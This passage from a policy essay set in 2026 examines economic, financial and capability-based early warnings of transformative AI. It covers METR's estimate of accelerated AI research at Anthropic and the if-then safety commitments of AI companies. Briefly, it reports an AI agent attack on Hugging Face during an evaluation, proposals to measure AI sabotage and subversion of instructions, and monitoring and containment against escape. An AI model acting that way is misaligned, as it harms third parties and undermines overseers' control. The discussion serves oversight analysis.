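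His data come from before the current generation of AI, so the tests would have to be repeated with newer data to assess the late 2020s. Even then, an early acceleration would be hard to detect. At his elasticity, if capital starts with a third of income, a 10 per cent improvement in its productivity raises that share by less than half a percentage point in a year. Ordinary changes in profits could easily hide this increase.

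Nordhaus's tests could also fail because capital's share of income may stay low and then rise suddenly. In Korinek and Suh's example, capital receives 9 per cent of income when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, and 91 per cent soon afterwards. An economist who checked capital's share at 80 per cent automation would conclude that no singularity was near. The tests are therefore most informative if AI is a close substitute for workers throughout the economy, and much less informative if tasks are complements.

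### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might give earlier warning because prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in the working paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to soon make them much richer or kill them, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

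A standard formula for the real interest rate shows the size of the effect:

*r* = ρ + η*g* + *m*

Here ρ measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth in consumption, η is how much people want to even out consumption over time, and *m* is the yearly chance of death from a catastrophe. Korinek and Suh set ρ at 4 per cent and η at 2. With no risk of catastrophe, growth of 2 per cent then gives an interest rate of 8 per cent, and the 18 per cent growth in their fully automated economy gives 40 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of death would add 5 percentage points. Real rates on government bonds are normally far below 8 per cent, so the formula is more useful for predicting the direction of change in rates than their level.

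*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds that companies would borrow heavily to build chip factories and power stations. It also suggests watching share prices, since companies that AI could replace should lose value while owners of AI and its inputs should gain. It treats 2023 markets as evidence that investors thought transformative AI by 2043 was unlikely.

Long-term interest rates could move ahead of either gradual or abrupt automation, but only if investors see it coming. Rates also respond to government deficits and central banks, and heavy borrowing for data centres could raise them even if AI proves disappointing. Investors who expect a catastrophe have little reason to bet on it, because they could not enjoy the winnings. Many investors also base their views on the same revenue and employment data that governments have. Low rates are therefore weak reassurance, but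 a sharp rise with no obvious fiscal or monetary cause would be a good reason to re-examine the technical evidence.

### Triggers for income support

Economic indicators are more useful as triggers for helping people who lose their income. The usual model is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed to start payments to households automatically in a recession. The rule triggers when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous twelve months.

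Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4 per cent and AI starts to raise it by 0.1 points a month. The three-month average reaches 4.5 per cent in the sixth month, and the figure comes out about a week later. Ordinary unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most American states, so extra support could begin about when the first people to lose their jobs run out of benefits. If AI instead raised unemployment by 1.5 points in a single month, the average would reach 4.5 per cent that same month, so the rule would work whether automation was gradual or abrupt.

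OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, first published in April 2026, proposes something similar for AI. According to Quartz, the plan would expand income support, wage insurance and cash payments once measures of AI-related job displacement crossed set limits, without a new law each time. The extra benefits would wind down as the labour market recovered.

Job displacement from AI is hard to measure. *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous commentary, notes that OpenAI's paper does not specify who would define the metrics. Employers often cut jobs for several reasons, and they can blame AI for losses caused by poor management or conceal AI's role to avoid criticism. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor. These reports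 would help researchers, but if a benefit depended on them, employers and workers would have reasons to dispute every case.

A general measure of unemployment avoids that argument. Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center want Congress to expand existing unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, including those who cannot prove that AI took their jobs. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes OpenAI's support for such a safety net. But total unemployment would respond slowly to a problem concentrated among graduates or a few occupations. A government could reduce this delay by adding a trigger based on employment in those groups.

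Automatic rules also make it less important to predict how far automation will go. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises Korinek and Suh's scenarios, concludes that it is important for policy to adapt because the scenarios differ so much. The payments can shrink if wages recover after a burst of automation. Otherwise they continue, although in that case the government would need a source of revenue other than taxes on wages.

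A late signal can still be useful for income support because it measures the harm itself, and the government can backdate payments to make up for much of the delay. False alarms are also tolerable. In July 2024, American unemployment crossed the Sahm threshold while the economy kept growing, partly because more people were looking for work. Payments triggered that month would have cost money, but officials could have ended them once the mistake became clear.

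Catastrophic risk lacks these features. The danger can come before any job losses, and no later payment can undo deaths. If the government in the example above, which needs twelve months to protect AI systems from theft, waited for the Sahm rule, its protections would be ready about eighteen months after unemployment began to rise. A thief could have taken a dangerous system long before then. OpenAI also uses different triggers for the two problems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) presents the company's request for mandatory national safety rules based on what AI systems can do.

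## Automation of AI research as an early signal

AI developers may automate much of their own research before AI takes over much other work. The earliest evidence would then be inside a few companies. Under the threshold framing, it might be the only early evidence, because AI's economic effects could stay small until late. Automated research could also shorten the remaining warning time by speeding up progress on every other AI ability, as on the silent path that Forethought describes.

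Davidson expects this order. He estimates that AI research will be 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time 20%-AI exists. He bases this on a guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that AI will by then have automated 20 to 40 per cent of the cognitive tasks in that research. He puts about a 15 per cent chance on a smaller effect and a 30 per cent chance on a larger one. If he is right, a speed-up of this size would suggest that 20%-AI is close or already here.

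### Share, speed-up and feedback

Discussions of automated research often fail to distinguish the share of research tasks that AI does, the factor by which it speeds up research, and whether that speed-up becomes self-sustaining. AI can do most of the tasks without speeding up research much, and a speed-up doesn't necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI takes over 80 days of the work and does it instantly, while the other 20 days of work take as long as before. The project now takes 20 days, so research is five times as fast, and no improvement in AI's part of the work can raise that figure. In general,

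speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s*)

where *a* is the share of working time that AI takes over and *s* is how much faster AI does that share. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work AI takes over | AI twice as fast | AI five times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 20 |

If AI does its share of research work instantly, raising that share from zero to 50 per cent only doubles the speed of research, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent quadruples it. The share can therefore rise for a long time before research gets much faster, which makes it an earlier signal than research speed but a poor guide to the current pace.

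Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A shortage of chips for experiments could hold research back in the same way.

Using AI to build better AI accelerates progress only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. If each generation also takes 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the next three take about 10, 8 and 6 months. With the same speedup, if each generation takes twice as much research as the one before, the next three take about 16, 21 and 28 months.

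### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about the share

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. AI "collaborates" when it does large chunks of work under close human direction. It "leads", the next higher level, when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

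To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. That copy may share the blind spots of the model whose work it rates. The sample may also include work that exists only because AI made it easy to do.

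The index counts only tasks that cross one line, so its abrupt rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may reflect only a modest improvement. Many of those tasks may have been just below the line in February. The figure also can't be converted into a speed-up. Research would be about 1.4 times as fast if the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, but supervising Claude takes time, and its help with the other tasks saves some.

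In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The extrapolation is based on only six months of self-rated data, which is weak evidence for such a forecast.

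In the same month, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim describes the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, but not the share of OpenAI's research it does or how much faster that research now goes. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

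### Readings of the twofold test

A more direct test is whether AI has at least doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. The pace matters more for warning time than the share of work automated, because it determines how long a safety margin lasts. Anthropic measures the pace by comparing how fast scores on its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are rising now with how fast they rose before.

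In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, that card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7.

The newest estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It used scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index alone, the factor was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval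 from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

The test is met only if AI caused the doubling in pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and estimated with much uncertainty that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of double. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has met the test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's own safety policy, according to thezvi.

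Faster AI progress is hard to attribute to automation because progress can accelerate for other reasons. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have introduced this new way of training and using models without help from AI.

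Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them. Accurate answers would still be compatible with a doubled pace of development. If half of development time is spent waiting for experiments or decisions that AI doesn't speed up, making the other half 12 times as fast makes development about 1.8 times as fast overall.

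METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But an average over a year understates the current pace if the pace is rising. If Anthropic's pace had climbed steadily over the year from the old rate to three times that rate, the average would be only twice the old rate.

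Taken at face value, the reading is at or above the top of the range Davidson expected by the time 20%-AI exists. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is still tiny compared with the value he thought such AI could add, as he would expect if AI automates research before other work. The reading is weaker evidence that 20%-AI exists, because progress on easily checked tasks at one company may not extend to office work in general.

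### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

If the pace of AI progress doubles once and then stays constant, the time to every later milestone halves, but progress does not accelerate further. Cunningham and co-authors judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not strong enough at the time for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal tasks, given earlier, also suggest that the level of AI work is high but not growing fast.

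METR's evidence is more worrying on this point. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

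Those contributions limit the speed-up as long as people make them, just as the last 20 days limited the research project above. The feedback could strengthen abruptly if AI took them over, so an evaluator looking for early warning should track the remaining human tasks at least as closely as the average share.

### What outsiders can check

Very little of this evidence is public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to trust its judgement about much of the evidence behind them.

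Tests of released models are a poor substitute for evidence from inside the companies. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. An outside evaluator who must wait for each release will therefore learn of a faster pace some months after the company does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

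Code is easier to count than research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. One common model multiplies code by other work, after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. If code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code gives

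8^(1/3) = 2

times as much research, and a higher weight gives more.

The result depends on how useful the extra code is. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase means either that extra code can replace other work or that much of it is worth less. A comment on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note describes the second possibility, in which developers test more product ideas but find good ones about as often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

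A controlled experiment would avoid this problem by comparing the same researchers with and without AI, but such experiments are becoming harder to run. In an update on its trials, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 per cent of the software developers it surveyed were keeping some tasks out of the trials because they did not want to do them without AI. The trials therefore leave out the work where AI helps most, and probably understate its effect.

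Surveys are easy to run, but people are bad at judging how much they gain from AI. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

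Public contests offer another independent measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and anyone can inspect the winning methods. METR has classified which improvements came from people and which from AI agents. This kind of tracking would let outsiders see AI starting to make useful discoveries without needing any company's permission to look, though a method that works on a small model may not work on the largest ones.

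### Proposals for regular reporting

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on the automation of AI research in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), warns that extreme scenarios are hard to detect or rule out in advance. It calls for better indicators because the existing evidence depends on patchy voluntary releases. Some observers see AI's role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an extension of ordinary software tools, and much of the evidence fits both views.

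*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and suggests who should collect each. Companies could fairly easily track how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of staff. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75 per cent. The share rises if AI agents replace people, but also if training runs get bigger, so Chan and colleagues want several measures read together. Outsiders could start by estimating headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources.

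If AI produces more research than people can review, errors or sabotage by AI systems could go unnoticed. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest recording how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often it subverts its instructions. They also want companies to measure whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August 2026. Its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a person. In one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development. Anthropic warns that this is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research often needs less computation.

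### Reasons to overstate or understate

AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how much of their research AI has automated. METR's assessment appeared in the same month as Anthropic's planned share sale, and investors may pay more for a company whose products help build their successors. Claims of rapid progress also support the case for regulation or a coordinated slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive was making at the time. Employees can share these motives or be sincerely alarmed. The think tank IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the United States government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, on the grounds that the companies were close to automating it fully.

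Companies also have reasons to understate the speed-up. A high reading can trigger expensive obligations under a company's own safety policy, invite regulation, or show competitors which methods work. METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An understatement need not be deliberate. METR (2026) had criticised the February risk report for relying on a small, coarse staff survey and overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all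 of it.

METR also has interests at stake, though weaker ones. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and it can repeat an assessment like this one only if a company invites it back.

McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Confidential reporting to governments, which Chan and colleagues propose, would partly resolve this conflict because officials could examine the evidence without competitors seeing it. Thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full assessment without waiting for such a system.

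## What if-then commitments assume about AI progress

AI companies have written if-then commitments into their safety policies since 2023. Because these commitments rely on direct tests of AI systems, they can provide warning even when AI has had little effect on revenue or employment. However, they work only if capability rises little between tests, or if developers are willing to stop until their protections are ready. Events in 2026 tested both conditions.

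### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire. The substitutes for directly testing whether AI can help a novice build a weapon vary in realism and cost. A developer could give novices harmless but equally difficult laboratory work, which is slow and expensive. It could also have novices consult a human expert playing the part of the AI over Slack, then turn the conversations into quick tests for a model. In 2024 most developers used the cheapest kind, the question sets mentioned earlier.

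*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes using "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, once models start to pass the tests that are easy to run. In one example, the AI guides an amateur through an entire task that is safe but as difficult as making a weapon. A model that did well might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show that, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should probably assume the capability is there and act. He offers limit evals partly as a backstop in case AI advances rapidly. But if the amateurs get six months, as in his description of a novice, developers may have replaced the tested model before the results arrive.

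His criteria for a good tripwire also affect how much warning developers need. He reserves if-then commitments for risks that are difficult to protect against, because developers can adopt easy protections as soon as a risk becomes plausible. This makes sense, but it means the commitments cover the protections that take longest to put in place. He also leaves out harms that society could limit after the first incidents. For example, if criminals used AI for fraud, banks might improve their detection before losses became very large.

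Karnofsky suggests six tripwires, including greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities and automating AI research. He leaves out other capabilities if one on the list should give early warning of them. Automated AI research, for example, should give warning of automated research in many other fields. This approach fails if capabilities arrive in an unexpected order.

Governments and standards bodies also need time. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought regulation based on if-then commitments might be possible in about two years. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities appeared within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain them. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the subject, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. The law was behind his timetable in November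 2026, when Amodei was still offering "an early outline" of possible American legislation, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

### Four frameworks

Three of the best-known sets of commitments are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A fourth is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a California law.

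| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Capability thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas | "Critical capability levels" | Risk tiers that each company defines, mainly by capability |
| **Frequency of tests** | No fixed interval; a risk report every 3–6 months, with extra analysis of much more capable models | Before release; by November 2026, a safety review before each stage of use | Regular, with no fixed interval | Lighter tests at points the company chooses; full assessment before release |
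| **Safety margin** | No number | No number; OpenAI has acted when it could not rule a level out | An alert threshold below each level | Required, but the company decides its size |
| **Duty to forecast the next level** | No dated forecast | No dated forecast | No dated forecast, but an alert should come before a model could reach the level between tests | Yes, an estimated timeline with reasons |
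| **Internal use** | Covered for sabotage and automated research | Covered; Critical protections apply during development | Covered for large-scale use of models that can automate AI research | Partly; lighter tests apply during development |

Only the Code requires a company to estimate when it will reach the next level. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions. This at least makes the company state how fast it expects progress to be, so others can later compare the forecast with what happened.

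Earlier policies specified more numbers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute below the danger level. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

Anthropic removed its buffer in October 2024 because it concluded that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In the same update, it allowed six months of improvements to accumulate between comprehensive assessments instead of three, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to develop better tests. More frequent testing can therefore reduce the quality of each test, particularly if the most realistic tests take months.

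When Anthropic must report on an internal model also depends on its own judgement. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

### When the pace doubles

An example in Anthropic's policy illustrates why the pace of progress matters. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. If the pace doubled, so that one year brought two years' progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and ninefold instead of threefold in six months.

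A developer might keep the old sixfold buffer, test every six months, and find that its current model is just below the trigger. At the normal pace, the next model it tests has three times as much effective compute, about half the danger level, and the developer has nearly four months left to finish its protections. At the doubled pace, the next model is already past the danger level, which effective compute reached about five weeks before the test.

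Whether the rule works therefore depends on the pace of AI progress, which METR estimated had roughly doubled at Anthropic by October 2026.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing whenever effective compute has grown by a fixed factor. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months of other improvements. A fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months at the normal pace in the example and 3.8 months at the doubled pace, so tests automatically become more frequent. But the protections still have to be ready sooner. With a sixfold buffer, a developer that fell just short of the trigger at one test would have about two months after the next test before the buffer ran out at the normal pace, and about one month at the doubled pace.

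Tests linked to computation can also miss improvements that need little of it. Karnofsky warns that a seemingly safe model may turn out to be dangerous with different prompts, further training or better tools. The software around a model can make a large difference by itself, as the two GPT-6 Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer could therefore test a model, find it safe, and make it dangerous a month later without training a new one.

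Some triggers are especially likely to give short notice because they concern whole jobs. Anthropic considers research automated if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could take the place of a world-leading specialist through a whole project. In both cases, the work resembles the chained jobs described earlier. A developer that tests only the whole job may see little change until late, so it also needs to test the individual steps.

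Anthropic's policy has a second condition for automated research, the twofold test described earlier, which also requires that the doubled pace seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic could meet this condition while people still do part of the work. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding protections. Such thresholds would give more warning under either framing.

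### Independence from the economy

None of the company triggers in the table requires a change in revenue, employment or economic growth. A capability test can still detect the danger if businesses are slow to adopt AI or a developer keeps its best system for its own research. If-then commitments are therefore less likely than economic monitoring to miss the silent path that Forethought describes. A developer on that path could find the breakthrough at its next test if it tests its internal models.

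This advantage depends on testing systems before release. If a rule covers only released products, a developer that keeps a system in-house avoids both producing the economic signals and setting off the trigger. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies all now cover some internal use, so they are better suited than release-only rules to capabilities that emerge out of public view.

Cost can still affect which conditions a system meets. A system that could replace Anthropic's researchers at ten times their cost would not meet the company's condition for replacing staff, though it might meet the condition on the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's hypothetical state system illustrates how a system can be dangerous even when it is too expensive to use widely.

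### Can a developer simply stop?

There is a good argument that if-then commitments need no assumption about gradual progress. AI capability usually rises because a developer trains a new model, and the developer can test that model before using it widely. If the test finds a large jump, the developer can lock the model away until its protections are ready. Taking twelve months to respond is then acceptable even with no advance warning, provided the model stays locked away throughout.

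OpenAI's later procedures come close to this. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and external use, with a safety review before a model can advance. The number of months since the last test matters less under such a system because every new model has to go through the same reviews.

The argument works best for risks that begin with public release. A trained model can be stolen before release, and an AI agent can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of this isolation. Developers need these precautions in place before they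 can safely test how capable a model is.

Stopping is also expensive, particularly after an abrupt jump, because the pause has to be much longer. If a response takes twelve months, a developer with nine months of warning has to delay its model by three months, while one with no warning has to delay for the full year as competitors continue. A pause by one company also does not protect the public from another company's models.

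If-then commitments can handle a sudden jump in capability only if developers contain new models before testing them and are prepared to stop until the necessary protections are ready. If developers cannot or will not do this, safety depends on capability rising slowly between tests.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI provides the clearest public record of how quickly a company can move through its own danger levels. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose that classification as a precaution, without having established that the model met the threshold.

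OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of tests. After more tests, it decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained on 1 September that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers but restricted its full cybersecurity abilities to a small group.

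Just under seven months passed between the first High designation and the first Critical one. A government that began a twelve-month response in February would have finished in February 2027, about five months after the Critical designation. If it had waited for the August announcement, it would have finished eleven months after the release. Anthropic's schedule is to report every three to six months, which would allow only one or two regular reports in a seven-month period.

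OpenAI could respond faster than a government because it controlled access to the model. The tests also found the danger before release, as they were meant to under the commitments. This supports the view that a developer can deal with rapid progress by holding a model back, though OpenAI had other safeguards ready and needed only a few weeks.

The seven months are a rough measure of progress, because OpenAI made both designations itself and they concern one area of risk. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not actually reached the High level in February, the time between the two levels was shorter than seven months.

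Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing needs. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company maintains that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. It matters which account is right because frequent testing depends on having enough people to run the tests and judge the results.

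### Acting on doubt

OpenAI's decisions in February and August both came before it had firm evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had acted in a similar way in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's name for a set of safeguards.)

Under an approach that acts on doubt, a developer has to show that a model is safe. Anthropic formally adopted this approach in October 2024, when it began to require a case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds.

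This approach provides a safety margin without specifying a number, but its size depends on the tests. If a cheap test cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the developer has to act early. A more accurate test may let the developer continue for longer, which makes better use of safe models but leaves less time to respond once the result changes from safe to dangerous. Developers that improve their tests therefore need to start some protections before the tests show that those protections are necessary.

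The approach can also be too cautious. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a standard that required this would, applied literally, trigger protections for every model. Under voluntary commitments, the developer usually decides how much doubt is enough to trigger them. A similar problem affects the protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the framework does not set a required level of confidence in safeguards. A company could then respond promptly to a trigger with inadequate protections.

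### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

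Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. If a careful company stops and its competitors continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The careful company also loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe, and that regulators or other third parties should judge whether each developer's safeguards are adequate.

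Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models that meet its threshold for automated research. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

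Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably when a company has the greatest commercial reason to keep going. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, races like this are common. The newsletter Transformer titled its February article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*.

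The case against the change is that any company can reason the same way. If every developer refuses to stop because the others will continue, none stops, even if all would prefer to. A firm pledge at least gives competitors evidence that one company will not exploit their pause. Anthropic's case is still reasonable, because a pledge it expected to break under pressure would give false reassurance.

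Other commitments contain similar exceptions. Karnofsky accepted in 2024 that companies might include "escape clauses" for a race against developers with weaker rules. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

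Anthropic added some internal checks. If it justifies a decision largely on the grounds that other companies create the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and promises to strongly consider doing so. These rules make a decision to continue more visible, but they do not give the company more time to prepare for a jump.

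### The pauses of July to September 2026

The best-known pauses of 2026 mostly followed incidents. The table gives the dates that the companies and press reports provide.

| Developer | Discovery or disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|
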